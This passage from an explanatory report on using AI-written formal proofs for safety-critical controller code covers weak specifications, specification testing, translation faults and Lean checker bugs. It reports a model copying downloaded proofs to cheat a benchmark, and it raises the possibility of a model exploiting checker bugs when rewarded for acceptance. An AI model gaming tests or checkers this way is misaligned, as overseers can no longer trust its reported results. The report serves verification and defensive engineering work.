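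Whole projects are harder, because a change to one module can invalidate proofs in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects with fixed specifications. The best agent wrote complete code and proved every specification for 27 of them, but it proved none on the hardest projects.

Models can also produce proofs far too long for people to read. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a security company's blog post, mentions Claude's complete 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem. Readers can still check the theorem's short statement and let Lean's kernel check the proof.

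For the same reason, a proof's origin does not matter. In early runs of *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark of systems code, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original projects in 11 attempts and copied their proofs. Copying is cheating in a benchmark, but a copied proof would protect the reactor as well as an original.

There is less evidence on controller code. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* covered only three control programs. Shutdown logic is simpler than many contest problems, so models can probably prove it correct. It may be harder to translate timers, scans and a manufacturer's dialect into formal logic without changing their meaning.

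### Specifications that ask too little

A checker compares a program only with the specification it receives. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on one set of simple tasks, but 94.7 percent of those accepted had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what the output must satisfy. For these programs, Dafny had proved only basic facts, such as that the program would finish.

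Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined requirement, although some of the others may have contained a meaningful condition of their own. The example in the prompt had no postcondition, so this result reflects the method more than the model. It still shows that a supplier's claim of "99 percent verified" might mean very little.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires such a reference. Between 11 and 15 percent of its fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. A translation fault or an incorrect test could explain some failures, but a weak specification is a likely cause. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the answer is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy it.

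Of 1,316 programs that the system had proved correct and run successfully on the tests, only 41 percent passed the additional checks on their specifications. So even a correct program can have a specification that would also accept an incorrect program.

On the reactor project, the most dangerous case is when a model writes both the program and the specification. It might define H(k) as "the filtered pressure is above 12 bar". The checker then accepts the four-line proof. But during a fast rise the filter discards every high reading, so H(k) is never true and the valve stays open. The faulty gripper program passed its formal check in a similar way.

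People also write incomplete specifications. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions among their benchmark problems, even though experts had reviewed them. In one problem, the program had to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number was absent, but the specification accepted −9 and −8.

### Testing a specification

Xie and colleagues found these gaps by turning postconditions into small programs and running them on correct and incorrect outputs. A good specification accepts the correct outputs and rejects the incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect outputs came from working code to which the researchers had deliberately added faults.

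An engineer can test the reactor's specification in the same way without a shutdown program. The engineer takes a dangerous sequence from the hazard analysis, such as readings of 9, 13, 17 and 21 bar with the valve output on throughout. The original formula rejects it because the output should be off in the fourth scan. The version based on filtered pressure accepts it, which exposes the mistake. Someone other than the model should choose these sequences, because the model's choices may also leave out fast rises.

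A second test checks for conditions that can never occur. If the sensor's highest possible reading is 10 bar, H(k) is always false, and the formula is true whatever the program does. The engineer should therefore use the tool to search for a run in which the pressure reading exceeds the limit for two scans, because if no such run exists, the proof shows nothing about what the program does.

Requirements can also contradict each other, so that no program can meet them all. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy. While building the benchmark, they used such proofs, and similar ones about the reference code, to find several errors that manual review had missed. A model that finds a contradiction in a specification is useful even if nobody trusts its judgement, because the checker can confirm the contradiction.

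Engineers also need to look for useless programs that satisfy the specification. For example, a program that never opens the valve satisfies the reactor's formula. A second property should require the output to stay on until the pressure has been too high for two scans. Without this property, the shutdown might stop production so often that operators bypass the shutdown.

None of these tests can show that the specification covers every hazard, but they make reviewers' work more manageable, because twenty properties are much easier to read than 3,000 lines of code.

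### Sensors, time and translation

The reactor's formula counts scans, not seconds. If a scan takes 0.1 seconds, the output goes off quickly, but the proof does not establish how long a scan takes. Worst-case execution time analysis could supply a limit. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a later version of Ladkin's paper, includes this analysis in its list of 26 tasks for which mature methods exist. Even with that limit, a valve that needs ten seconds to close may be too slow for the fastest rise.

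If the sensor sticks at 8 bar, the program can satisfy its specification while the vessel bursts. A proof therefore leaves the hardware's PFDavg of 3.5 × 10⁻³ unchanged. Proving the right property would remove the filter's contribution of 2 × 10⁻² and bring the shutdown back within its target of 5 × 10⁻³.

Translation between languages is another possible source of error. Serbanuta and colleagues had to translate Rust into Lean before proving anything. They ran both versions on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement, but this step in the chain still rests on testing rather than proof. The compiler must also produce machine code that does what the proved source code specifies.

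Engineers can choose which translator to trust. Lean (2026) describes privacy software at Amazon Web Services whose deployed version comes from a custom code extractor rather than the Lean compiler, so the company has to trust the extractor.

A test of an AI-written compression library shows where faults can remain after a proof. Ten agents had written the library in Lean and proved that decompressing its output restores the original data. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent ran 105 million automated tests with unusual or damaged inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses, and a crash in a part of the library that nobody had verified. In a safety controller, either could matter as much as a fault in the proved logic.

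### Faults in the checker

Trail of Bits found a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiled code. For a request to extract one character from a position far past the end of a text, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. The researchers used both answers to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Their proof depended on an option that makes Lean rely on the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean lists this extra assumption on request, and Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that used it.

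The kernel can be wrong too. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of a fault from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug in how it handled certain data types. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report with a smaller example.

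A second, separately written checker offers some protection. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, an external checker called nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar found a different bug in nanoda and showed that one proof could exploit both bugs. Two checkers are therefore less independent when someone searches for weaknesses than when the errors are ordinary mistakes. A model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof could carry out such a search without malicious intent.

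A proof about reactor shutdown should need only simple logic, so a project can forbid the more exotic features where checker bugs tend to occur. The project should also keep the proof files after the reactor starts up. If the checker's developers later fix a bug, the owner can rerun the old proof on the corrected version in minutes and see whether it relied on the bug.
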